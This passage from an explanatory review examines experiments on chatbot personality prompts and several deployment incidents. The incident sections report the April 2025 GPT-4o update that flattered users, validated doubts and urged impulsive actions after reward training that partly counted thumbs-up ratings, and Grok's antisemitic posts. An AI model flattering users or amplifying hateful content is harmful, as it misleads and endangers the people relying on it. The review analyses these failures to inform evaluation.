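A chatbot's style could also affect users' lives outside the conversation. In the largest test so far, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*).

Each participant was assigned to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Instructions to the model made the voice more or less expressive. The outcomes were loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

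Neither the voice nor the type of conversation significantly affected any of the four outcomes, although the chatbot and the users behaved differently across conditions. So an expressive voice changed the conversations but had no detectable effect on how lonely or dependent people were.

This null result is much more informative than the one from the activity coach. If the researchers divided participants evenly, about 327 people used each of the two voices. A comparison of that size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations, or a smaller one after adjusting for initial scores. A large effect is therefore unlikely, at least at this level of use. *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, by Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues, reports that participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot, or about two and a half hours over the four weeks.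 People who talk to a companion chatbot every evening could respond differently.

Many press reports describe an earlier analysis, which Fang, Liu and colleagues posted in March 2025 as *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They reported that loneliness had fallen on average by the end of the trial, most of all among people who had used the engaging voice. The revised abstract no longer supports a special benefit of that voice. The average fall in loneliness is also hard to attribute to the chatbot, because the trial had no group without one.

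In every condition of the trial, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. People who trusted the chatbot more or felt more socially attracted to it also tended to report more dependence and problematic use. Many experimenters treat higher trust as a success, and this link is a reason for them to measure dependence too.

However, the researchers assigned the style and not the amount of use. Ophir and colleagues, writing about the first version, argue that lonely people may simply have used the chatbot more. They also object that the researchers predicted final scores instead of changes in scores. This second objection is weaker, because the analysis adjusted for initial scores:

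final score = a + b × initial score + c × use

Subtracting the initial score from both sides gives

change in score = a + (b − 1) × initial score + c × use

The coefficient for use, c, is the same in both equations, so switching to changes would not alter the estimated link between use and loneliness, as long as the analysis still adjusted for initial scores. That adjustment also largely accounts for the possibility that lonely people used the chatbot more from the start, but it doesn't account for events during the study. For example, someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and also use the chatbot more often, without the chatbot having caused the loneliness.

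### What a session, several weeks and a chat log can show

A prompt's effect is easiest to isolate in a single session, because researchers control nearly everything and few participants drop out. But the choices rarely have consequences, since participants give away imaginary money or describe invented symptoms. Some researchers address this with games that use real payments, but participants can't risk a real secret in these games.

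Over several weeks, the novelty of a friendly style can wear off, and users find out whether the advice works. But some users also leave, which can distort the results. If a blunt coach drives away everyone who dislikes it, the remaining users will rate it highly, and its average rating could exceed that of a gentler coach that kept its dissatisfied users. Switching versions every week, as Li and colleagues did, reduces this problem, but habits formed with one version carry over to the next.

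Chat logs can reveal changes that users would never report. Nobody in the health experiment would have noticed writing five more characters per message. Logs also don't depend on memory, unlike interviews or self-reported steps. But they can't show what people decided not to type, or whether they later regretted what they typed.

The clearest gap between how people judge a chatbot and how they behave with it appears in the interviews by Cao and colleagues. Someone who has just told a chatbot about their father's death may still answer "no" when asked whether it cares about them, so a low empathy rating would be a poor guide to how much that person discloses. In the coaching trial, the gap was between what the texts contained and what people noticed. No resulting change in behaviour has been proven.

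Researchers could test disclosure directly by randomly assigning people to discuss a personal problem with either a warm or a plain chatbot. Readers who don't know which prompt was used could then count the sensitive details in each log. Because the logs would contain real secrets, the researchers would need some of the protections the interviewees asked for, starting with strict limits on access and a fixed deletion date.

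## Differences between groups of users

An average effect can hide opposite reactions. If a warm prompt raised trust by half a point in half the participants and lowered it by half a point in the rest, average trust would not change. An average from one group of users may also not apply to others. For example, the participants in the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues were young, and older users might weigh warmth and competence differently.

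To find out whether a prompt affects groups of users differently, researchers have to vary the prompt and compare its effect between groups. Some only compare how groups rate the same chatbot, which can't show how the groups would react to a different one.

### Human-like design in six countries

In the first study of *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes in their own language, mostly about everyday topics such as food. They then rated it from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely human-like). The average rating was 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

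Part of that gap may come from how people use rating scales, since people in some countries choose the ends of a scale more readily than people elsewhere. The second study avoids this problem because it compares people within each country. It had 2,400 participants, 400 in each of six countries, and varied two factors:

| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Design features | Robot emoji, fast and steady replies, neutral tone | Human emoji and name, varying speed and length, informal tone with emojis |
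| Sociability | Factual and focused on the task | Warm and empathetic, asks social questions, adapts to the user's style |

Of the two factors, only sociability was set mainly by a personality prompt. The design features combined some prompted style, such as the informal tone, with interface changes. Each factor was either low or high, which gave four versions of the chatbot, with about 600 people each.

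Human-like design features alone raised ratings of human-likeness by 0.20 points compared with the version low on both design features and sociability, and sociability alone raised them by 0.18. Both together raised them by 0.39, almost exactly the sum, so neither factor seems to have strengthened the other's effect. Ratings of competence and intelligence did not change significantly.

People also wrote more to the most human-like version (d = 0.25), but it is unclear whether they sent more messages or longer ones. The article's text reports the number of messages, while the matching chart is labelled as their average length. The chatbot also wrote more, and each side may have encouraged the other to do so.

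Participants did not trust the most human-like version of the chatbot more than the least human-like one. In a trust game played with 100 points that they could exchange for money, they gave the two versions practically identical amounts (d = 0.002). With 600 people per version, the data are compatible with a true difference between about −0.11 and 0.12 standard deviations, and a formal test ruled out differences of 0.20 or more. This is much stronger evidence against a sizeable effect than the null result on donations to the fundraiser Alex.

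However, this result applies to an unusual partner, because the researchers told participants that the AI was trying to maximise its own points. A friendly manner is a poor reason to ignore that. A chatbot that claims to be on the user's side might benefit more from seeming human. Still, the result fits the finding by Kadambi and colleagues that expressing shared feelings made a chatbot seem more human without raising trust.

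### Brazil and Japan

The effects of human-like design differed by country. In Brazil, it made people more willing to use the chatbot again and more likely to see it as a potential friend, and they reported more trust in it and wrote more. In Japan, it made people less willing to use the chatbot again, less likely to see it as a friend and less trusting.

The falls in Japan occurred in the version with human-like design features and low sociability, so they aren't evidence that Japanese users dislike a warm personality. Those users may have disliked the emojis, the uneven reply speed or the informal tone, which can sound rude in a language with elaborate polite forms. The written results for Brazil do not specify the version, so they can't be attributed to the sociability prompt either.

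Schimmelpfennig and colleagues write that the "same design choices" that worked in Brazil caused a backlash in Japan. This is true only if both results came from the same version of the chatbot. They suggest, but did not test, that Japanese users' familiarity with human-like machines may have raised their expectations and made them quicker to notice inauthenticity.

The article also overstates how uniform the effect on human-likeness was. According to the abstract, the design raised it "across all sampled countries". However, the most human-like version had a significant effect in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not in Egypt, India or Japan. These results alone don't show that the effect differed between the two sets of countries.

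### When two groups really differ

A country had only about 100 people per version. The smallest difference that an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting is roughly

smallest d = 2.8 × √(2 / people per version)

With 600 people per version, the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect is 0.16 standard deviations. With 100, it is 0.40. Most of the effects on trust in earlier experiments were smaller than 0.40, so a typical effect would usually go undetected in a single country.

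For this reason, a significant effect in one country and a non-significant one in another do not prove that the countries differ. Suppose a prompt has these effects, with 100 people per version in each country:

| | Effect (d) | Standard error | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Country B | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Difference between A and B | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The prompt may work equally well in A and B, even though its effect was statistically significant only in A. The difference between the two effects is smaller than its own standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary if researchers repeated the experiment with new participants.

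The right test compares the effects directly. Researchers usually do this with an interaction term in a regression:

trust = a + b × prompt + c × group + d × (prompt × group)

Here prompt and group are each 0 or 1. The prompt changes trust by b in the first group and by b + d in the second, so d is the difference between the groups. This is the number that needs a p-value, and it is also the hardest to estimate. An experiment with 100 people per version in each country will usually detect a difference between two effects only if it is at least about 0.56 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.30 would take about 350 people per version in each group, or 1,400 in total.

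Two significant effects in opposite directions are better evidence that countries differ. If the same version had significantly raised trust in Brazil and lowered it in Japan, the difference between the countries would also have been significant. But the experiment made 108 comparisons, testing three versions against the basic one on six outcomes in six countries. About five of these would be significant by chance even if the design had no effect anywhere. Chance results also tend to cluster, because someone who happens to dislike a chatbot will give it low ratings for trust, friendship and future use alike.

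Significant effects in small groups are also likely to be overestimates. With 100 people per version, an estimate has to reach about 0.28 to be significant. If the true effect is 0.10, every significant estimate in the right direction will be at least almost three times the true effect. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call their country analyses exploratory and advise against drawing definitive conclusions about individual countries. The results are a good reason for a company to test a product in each country where it is sold, but not to write different personalities for Brazil and Japan.

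### Matching the user's personality

People tend to like others who resemble them (similarity-attraction). If this extended to chatbots, a developer could raise trust by giving each user a chatbot with a similar personality. In *Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2025), researchers at Northeastern University tested this idea with 150 adults in the United States, who each had ten minutes to plan a day in New York with GPT-4o. The chatbot had three versions, which were low, medium or high on all of the Big Five personality traits at once. The researchers replaced neuroticism with its opposite, emotional stability, so the high version was calm as well as lively.

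Northeastern Global News' *People prefer to talk to chatbots that share similar personality traits* gives sample replies to a user's question about cultural activities. The high version began, "Manhattan is like a cultural playground! How exciting!" The low version just named a Broadway show and the Museum of Modern Art and asked whether either interested the user.

| Average rating | Low | Medium | High |
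|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.30 | 5.79 | 5.52 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 7) | 4.93 | 5.67 | 5.43 |
| Intention to use it (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 5.26 | 4.58 |
| Intelligence (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 4.31 | 3.82 |
| Human-likeness (1 to 5) | 2.82 | 3.48 | 3.06 |

The medium version scored significantly higher than the low one on all of these and on likeability. It scored significantly higher than the high version only on intelligence and likeability, so the experiment does not show that people trust a moderate chatbot more than a very expressive one. One participant compared the high version to "a teenage cheerleader". Because all five traits changed together, the results can't show which was too strong.

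Rahman and Desai argue that commercial chatbots resemble the less popular high version, since several models score near the maximum for agreeableness and openness by default. But those scores come from questionnaires, which don't reliably show how a model's replies sound, and the experiment didn't test the default persona for comparison.

To measure similarity, Rahman and Desai gave the participants a short personality questionnaire and compared their scores with the chatbot's settings:

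similarity = 1 − distance / √80

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences across the five traits. The largest possible distance is √80, so similarity runs from 0 to 1. Similarity correlated with every rating, including trust (0.29) and likeability (0.30). *Northeastern Global News* made this result its headline.

Most of the correlation between similarity and ratings could come from differences between the chatbot versions rather than from how well each one matched the user. The questionnaire used a scale from 1 to 5, and the chatbot's settings counted as 1, 3 or 5. Someone with the sample's average scores would have a similarity of 0.80 to the medium version, 0.62 to the high one and 0.34 to the low one. The medium version, which was the most popular, was therefore also the most similar to the typical participant. If everyone preferred it for some other reason,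 similarity would still correlate with the ratings.

Rahman and Desai checked for this by comparing people who had used the same version. Similarity then explained another 2.5 per cent of the variance in trust, which was barely significant (p = 0.049), and did not significantly improve the prediction of any other rating they report. They also sorted participants into three clusters by how well their traits matched the chatbot's. The well-matched cluster gave the highest ratings, but 77 per cent of its members had used the medium version, so the version may explain those ratings.

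The experiment therefore supports giving a chatbot moderate rather than very weak personality traits, at least for planning a trip, but provides little evidence for matching its personality to the user's. A better test would vary the traits separately, so that some quiet people get a quiet chatbot that is also organised and friendly.

### Some pairings work worse than others

In *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) varied the Big Five traits separately by prompting GPT-4o to be high or low on each at random. They paired it with 1,258 people in the United States, and each pair had 40 minutes to create advertisements for a think tank. Participants learned only afterwards whether their partner was a person or an AI. Another 1,168 people rated the 7,266 advertisements.

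The three largest effects were all harmful. Prompting the chatbot to be high rather than low in conscientiousness lowered the quality of extraverted people's advertisements by 0.39 standard deviations and neurotic people's by 0.26. Prompting it to be high rather than low in agreeableness lowered the quality of conscientious people's advertisements by 0.29. In all three pairings the person and the chatbot had different traits, but so did they in some successful pairings. People high in openness, for example, wrote better text with a conscientious chatbot. Ju and Aral conclude that neither similarity nor difference explains which pairings work.

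The regression scaled each human trait from 0 to 1, so the drop of 0.39 is the expected change from the least to the most extraverted person possible. For two people a quarter of the scale apart, it would be about 0.10. The prompts changed the chatbot's wording only slightly (d between 0.12 and 0.17 on measures of each trait), so the larger effects on the finished work are somewhat surprising.

Ju and Aral corrected for testing 25 combinations of human and chatbot traits, which makes these results less likely to be due to chance. They also found that the chatbot challenged people a little less in the three worst pairings, which may have hurt the work. But no pairing significantly changed how well people thought the team had worked together. A pairing that improves an advertisement may not make people trust the chatbot more, and the experiment did not measure trust separately.

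### Shared opinions matter more than shared extraversion

A chatbot can also resemble its user by expressing the same opinion. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) compared the effects of a shared opinion and a shared personality in an experiment with 1,000 people in the United Kingdom. The researchers measured each participant's extraversion and opinion on one of five topics, such as space exploration or higher taxes on the rich. Participants then discussed the topic for three to five minutes with GPT-5, which the researchers had randomly prompted to be extraverted or introverted and to argue for or against the topic.

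The table shows standardised effects from a joint analysis. An effect of 0.22 means that a rise of one standard deviation in similarity went with a rise of 0.22 standard deviations in the rating.

| Rating | Shared opinion | Shared level of extraversion |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Competence | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Satisfaction | 0.16 | −0.05 |

People trusted a chatbot more, and found it warmer and more competent, when it argued for what they already believed. Matching their level of extraversion did not raise trust, and the estimated effects were slightly negative.

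Users trusted the extraverted and introverted chatbots about equally on average (3.42 and 3.37 out of 5). However, introverts trusted the introverted chatbot less than extraverts did, while both groups trusted the extraverted one about equally. Eder and colleagues suggest that a reserved chatbot leaves the user to keep the conversation going, which introverts may find harder.

Their results for competence show why such contrasts need a direct test. The link between a participant's extraversion and the competence rating was 0.18 for the introverted chatbot (p = 0.04) and near zero for the extraverted one. If the two estimates are similarly uncertain, the difference between them has a p-value of about 0.12. The joint estimate for competence is also compatible with no effect of matching. The patterns for trust and satisfaction are stronger but also concern only one trait.

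Participants found the chatbot more persuasive when it agreed with them, but they changed their opinions more after talking to one that disagreed. Some of this change may be regression to the mean, because people who give an unusually extreme answer once tend to give a more moderate one the next time, even without a debate in between. When the chatbot argues the opposite view, this shift looks like persuasion. A group that answered the opinion questions twice without a conversation would have shown how much change to expect anyway.

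Because users preferred chatbots that agreed with them, developers who keep adjusting a prompt to maximise trust ratings may make a chatbot sycophantic, even if they only meant to adapt its personality. The topics in this experiment were matters of opinion, but the same preference could lead users to give higher trust ratings to a chatbot that confirms a factual error.

### Gender, age and experience with AI

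*Interacting with a Chatbot-Based Advising System* (Kuhail, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) was an early test of gender differences among users, and it used scripted chatbots rather than a prompted language model. In the study, 43 students in Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and the United States asked three chatbots for academic advice. All three gave the same information, but one was agreeable, one conscientious and one extraverted. Students trusted the agreeable chatbot most (4.03 out of 5) and the conscientious one least (3.60).

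Kuhail and colleagues compared men's and women's ratings of each chatbot on four measures: trust, authenticity, intention to use it and intended engagement. None of the 12 comparisons was significant. But with 29 women and 14 men, the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it was very large, at least about 0.9 standard deviations. They recommend repeating the study with a more balanced sample. They did not test whether a change of personality affected men and women differently.

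Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had many more participants in their first study and found no significant gender difference in how human-like the chatbot seemed. Nor did it matter how much people had used AI before. Age did make a difference. Their estimates describe a curve:

rating = a + 0.058 × age − 0.0006 × age²

The curve rises until the age of about 48 (0.058 / 0.0012) and then falls. It predicts that a 48-year-old's rating of how human-like the chatbot is will be about half a point higher than a 20-year-old's and about 0.3 points higher than a 70-year-old's. These numbers are approximate because the published figures are rounded. Country may also explain part of the fall, because Japan and Germany have relatively old populations and participants there gave low ratings. Everyone in this study used the same chatbot, so the age pattern does not show that a warmer prompt would affect people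 in their forties most.

In an experiment that varied the chatbot's prompt, Ju and Aral found that the chatbot's personality affected the quality of people's advertisements differently depending on their prior experience with AI. They treat this result as exploratory, and it concerns the advertisements, not trust.

### Young adolescents and their parents

The clearest evidence on a particular age group comes from *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025). The researchers recruited 284 parent-child pairs in the United States, with children aged 11 to 15. Parents and children read two short conversations, generated with GPT-4.5, in which a student complained to a chatbot that classmates had ignored their ideas. In the relational version, the chatbot used phrases such as "I care" and "I've got your back". In the transparent version, it gave similar advice in a more informational tone and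 pointed out that AI has no feelings.

| Preferred style | Adolescents | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Transparent | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Both equally | 19.4% | 17.8% |

These percentages leave out people who wanted neither chatbot or were unsure. Kim and colleagues tested the difference between adolescents and parents directly and found it significant. However, they describe the parents as choosing a style for their child, so the gap reflects parental caution as well as age. More than half of the parents still chose the relational style.

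Adolescents rated the relational chatbot higher for trust (3.95 against 3.64 out of 5) and much higher for emotional closeness (3.62 against 2.83). They also rated it higher for helpfulness (4.29 against 3.88), a wider gap than the one for trust. Kim and colleagues conclude that the two styles seemed similarly helpful, because the difference in helpfulness was not significant in their adjusted analysis. However, given the number of participants and the reported spread of scores, a simple comparison of the averages would be clearly significant. The adolescents probably did find the relational chatbot more helpful, and this may be one reason they trusted it.

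Kim and colleagues also compared the adolescents who preferred each style. The scales below have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in the reference population.

| Average score | Preferred relational | Preferred transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of family relationships | 46.6 | 51.9 |
| Stress | 55.8 | 51.6 |
| Anxiety | 51.3 | 44.9 |

All three differences were significant, but the difference in stress mostly became uncertain after further adjustments. Depression did not differ significantly. Social isolation, the measure closest to loneliness, was somewhat higher among those who preferred the relational style, but no two groups differed significantly on this measure.

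Adolescents who preferred the relational style were about as anxious as the average young person, while those who preferred the transparent style were unusually calm. The researchers conclude that the relational style can especially appeal to vulnerable adolescents, but these anxiety scores suggest a weaker conclusion. Only about 35 adolescents preferred the transparent style, so the averages for that group are uncertain. The data also can't show whether anxiety causes the preference, though a company might want to know about the link either way.

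Boys rated the relational chatbot slightly higher than girls did on all five scales, including trust, but their ratings of the transparent chatbot did not differ significantly. Finding a significant difference for only one chatbot does not prove that boys respond more strongly to the relational style. Younger adolescents also trusted the relational chatbot slightly more than older ones did, but age explained only about 2 per cent of the variance in trust.

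The adolescents in the experiment read a conversation about someone else's bad day, which is very different from confiding in a chatbot. Their choices show which style appeals to them at first sight, but not whether those who choose the relational style later depend on it.

### Neurodivergent, lonely and older users

Research reviewed in *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) suggests that many neurodivergent people, such as those with autism or ADHD, find chatbots' default replies too neurotypical and add their own preferences to the prompt. In one of the studies it covers, autistic workers who wanted help with communication preferred a language model's replies to people's because the model's were neutral in tone and went step by step. Less warmth might therefore suit some neurodivergent users better.

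A chatbot's style could matter most when a user is struggling. According to *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026), autistic people use ChatGPT to organise tasks, manage intense emotions and translate between autistic and non-autistic ways of communicating. One person wrote to it from a public pool because they were overwhelmed. At such a moment, a long sympathetic reply might be harder to use than three short steps, but this guess needs testing.

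A narrow search found no experiment that compared how neurodivergent users and other people react to differently prompted chatbots. Fifteen of the adolescents in the study by Kim and colleagues had an autism diagnosis, but the researchers only adjusted for the diagnosis in their analysis. The persona drift experiments on ADHD had models play people with the condition, so they provide no evidence about users who have it.

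The search also found no such comparison between lonely and less lonely adults. Fang and colleagues measured loneliness as a possible result of using a chatbot for four weeks, which does not show whether an expressive style affects lonely people differently. The experiments described above also do not show how a change of prompt affects older adults or adults with a mental health condition. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues list children, older adults and lonely people among the groups that need further research. Their participants talked about everyday subjects such as food, where a misjudged tone does little harm.

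## Prompt changes and personality settings in deployed chatbots

In an experiment, researchers decide which version of a chatbot each participant uses. Companies often change a deployed chatbot for all users, and may change the model and the prompt within days of each other. These changes affect people with real problems, and more of them than any experiment could include, but it is hard to tell afterwards which change caused which effect.

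### GPT-4o in April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to praise almost anything users wrote. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company then made two corrections, one to the prompt and one to the model:

| Date | Change | What it altered |
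|---|---|---|
| 24–25 April | Release of the updated model | Weights |
| 27 April, late at night | New system prompt | Prompt |
| 28 April, taking about 24 hours | Return to the previous model | Weights |

The problem arose during reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give replies that score well on a combination of reward signals. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

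An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a blunt correction scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. On the main signal alone, the correction wins. If user feedback counts for 30 per cent of the total, the flattering reply wins:

correction: 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8

flattery: 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.9

OpenAI's checks before the release did not include a test for sycophancy. The tests it did run looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test (a comparison of two versions on live users) seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it counted thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and a model trained to earn them should score well.

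People suspected the system prompt because Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote early on that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) gives the wording, which a user had extracted from ChatGPT. The old prompt contained instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". The new one contained instructions to be warm yet honest and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

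OpenAI later said that the line about the user's vibe had not caused the problem, and Willison notes that it had reportedly been in the prompt for much longer. The new prompt was a stopgap until the company could restore the previous model.

### Why the prompt's share is unknown

To find out how much the prompt contributed, one would need to know how sycophantic ChatGPT was in four situations:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
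|---|---|---|
| Previous model | Before the update | After the rollback, if OpenAI kept the new prompt |
| Updated model | From the release to 27 April | From 27 April until the rollback |

Comparing the columns would show the effect of the prompt, and comparing the rows the effect of training. OpenAI's account doesn't include a sycophancy rate for any of the four cells.

The old prompt line, "match the user's vibe", may have made the updated model worse even if it was harmless with the previous one. It could have led a model newly trained to please users to agree with them, while the previous model would only have copied their slang. OpenAI's statement that the line was not the cause doesn't rule this out.

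Even if the new prompt worked, that wouldn't show that the old one was to blame. The new prompt dropped the request to match the user and also banned flattery, and a ban can suppress a habit that comes entirely from training. OpenAI says it changed the prompt to reduce the harm quickly, but it doesn't say how well this worked. It could still settle whether the old prompt was to blame by testing both models with both prompts on the same set of messages, without involving any users.

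### Grok in July 2025

The chatbot Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation at length. A code update the night before had brought back outdated instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. xAI ran ablations, in which researchers remove parts of a system to see what changes, and blamed three lines:

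- one describing Grok as unafraid to offend "people who are politically correct"
- one asking it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply
- one asking it to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging

According to xAI, these lines made Grok put being engaging above its core values and reinforce whatever views a thread already contained, including hate speech. This is plausible because the model computes its reply from text that includes the earlier posts. It is also hard to reproduce the tone of an antisemitic post without some of its content.

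An ablation keeps the model fixed and changes only the instructions, a comparison missing from the GPT-4o episode. But xAI's statement contains no figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether one line was enough or all three were needed. The line about political correctness also affects more than tone, since it encourages the model to say offensive things.

Other parts of the explanation are disputed. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", but Engadget reports that some of the posts appeared without such prompting. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts* quotes the historian Angus Johnston, who called the company's and Musk's explanations "easily falsified". Musk had announced a significant improvement to Grok a few days earlier, so another change may have played a part. xAI removed the old instructions and said it would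 publish the new system prompt, which would let outsiders check at least the wording.

### A habit that outlasted its prompt

ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt instructed the model to be a playful mentor and "undercut pretension through playful use of language". *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the growing use of goblins and gremlins in its models' metaphors largely to this personality.

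Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of goblins. The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many as the average response in the other styles:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

The prompt was only part of the reason. OpenAI had also trained its models to play the Nerdy personality well, and the reward signal used in that training favoured replies that mentioned these creatures. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked, the signal gave higher scores to replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to replies to the same problem that contained neither word.

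OpenAI then tracked the two words during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in both cases, although the reward applied only with the prompt. The examples used for later training also included replies containing the words, which made the model use them even more.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality setting in March 2026. Its *ChatGPT release notes* gave simpler options and better responses as the reasons, and did not mention goblins. The next model, GPT-5.5, never had the setting, but it used words like "goblin" more than GPT-5.4 did because GPT-5.5's training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI therefore added a prompt to its coding agent, Codex. Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* reports that the prompt banned mentions of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons unless they were "absolutely and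 unambiguously relevant".

A personality setting can thus affect people who never choose it, if the company trains the model to perform that personality. This case is more informative than the GPT-4o episode because it compares responses with and without the prompt, although a habit of mentioning goblins may spread more easily than, for example, a tendency to flatter.

Real use exposes faults that nobody thought to test for. ChatGPT's users complained that it had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI included goblins in the resulting investigation only because a safety researcher had seen a few. But usage data alone rarely reveal the cause of a fault, and the companies that hold the data have reputations to protect. Companies could learn much more by randomly assigning users different prompts for the same model, and outsiders could learn more if the companies published the results.

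### From one default to a menu

OpenAI introduced four ready-made personalities besides the default with GPT-5 in 2025: Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. With GPT-5.1 that November, it renamed them and added Professional, Candid and Quirky, as SD Times' *OpenAI's latest update delivers GPT-5.1 models* reports. In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, OpenAI's Fidji Simo argued that a single default "clearly can't meet everyone's needs", just as human assistants shouldn't all behave the same way.

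In December 2025, ChatGPT added separate controls for qualities such as warmth and enthusiasm. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe* described them as a response to complaints that GPT-5 lacked warmth. Since July 2026, paid subscribers have also been able to write up to 5,000 characters of standing instructions, up from 1,500.

ChatGPT now offers a default and six other base styles: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. Users can also set each of four features (warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists) to "More", "Default" or "Less". These settings allow 7 × 3⁴ = 567 combinations, not counting any written instructions.

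OpenAI says that saved memories, such as a preference for serious answers, and instructions given during a conversation can weaken or override the personality a user chooses for ChatGPT. The personality shouldn't carry over into things the user asks ChatGPT to produce, so a cover letter written with the Cynical style should not be sarcastic.

The default changes too. In March 2026 OpenAI reduced ChatGPT's use of teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…", and in May it made a new model, GPT-5.5 Instant, the default. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported that this model used fewer unnecessary emojis and warned that even subtle changes in tone can provoke a backlash. Someone who keeps the warmth setting on "More" may therefore get a different degree of warmth after each update.

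### A personality written as a prompt

In its guide for developers, OpenAI prints four complete personality prompts, called Professional, Efficient, Fact-Based and Exploratory. The Fact-Based one contains much more than a tone:

| Subject | Instruction, in summary |
|---|---|
| Manner | Be plainspoken and direct, without emojis |
| Feedback | Correct clearly, but with kindness and support |
| Disagreement | Don't agree with claims that conflict with evidence |
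| Missing information | Say what is unclear, state assumptions or ask, and don't guess |
| Sources | Cite web pages and invent nothing |
| Documents for the user | Let their purpose determine the style |

In its guide, OpenAI advises developers to keep personality prompts to "how the agent responds, not what it must do". But its own example goes beyond that limit, since it includes refusing to guess or to accept a false claim, which changes the content of an answer. OpenAI also says that a personality helps to control "decision-making style", which is more than tone.

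The Exploratory prompt contains instructions to be enthusiastic and include "fun facts", but also to prioritise accuracy. This combination is sensible because, in earlier tests, prompting for warmth alone sometimes made models less accurate.

The guide shows one sample reply for each prompt, but not what the model would have written without the prompt. With the Fact-Based prompt, the model searched the web and correctly reported that the United States has 11 federal holidays in 2026, but it might well have done so anyway. OpenAI recommends starting with a short prompt and testing it. A useful first test is to run the same requests without the personality instructions.

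### Whether the settings change only the tone

OpenAI says that a personality changes only how ChatGPT communicates, not its abilities or safety rules. It makes a similar promise about its newer controls in *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, saying that users "keep the same capabilities". Even if this is true, users could still get different advice, because a model that can give a warning may not give it in every style.

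OpenAI's sample replies differ in content. Asked for tips on preparing for a job interview, the warmer ChatGPT recommends having strong stories, practising aloud and being curious about the team. The less warm one also recommends researching the company and confirming the logistics. In another example, a user asks whether they are overthinking an unanswered message. The Friendly reply begins with "Probably", while the Efficient one says nothing can be concluded without more data.

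These are single replies chosen to illustrate a style, and the same setting might produce different advice on a second attempt. They are a reason to test whether warmth removes useful content, but they do not prove that it does. Testing is especially worthwhile because OpenAI says that "Less" warmth keeps a reply's length and completeness, and does not say this in its description of "More".

A proper test would ask the same model the same questions several times under each setting, to separate the setting's effect from ordinary variation. Some questions should come from users who are upset or mistaken, because the errors that warm prompts caused in earlier experiments often appeared there and not on plain questions. Raters would then check which facts, warnings and recommendations each reply contained, ignoring its tone. Researchers would also need OpenAI's real settings, because their own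 instruction to "be warm" could be stronger or weaker.

Such a test has to be large to support a claim of no change. If about 85 per cent of answers are correct, and the answers under two settings are independent, measuring the difference to within 2 percentage points takes about

2 × 0.85 × 0.15 × (1.96 / 0.02)² ≈ 2,450 answers per setting.

Using the same questions for both usually reduces that number. Testing all 567 combinations would still be impractical, so researchers could begin with the two extremes of warmth.

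### What people choose when they have sliders

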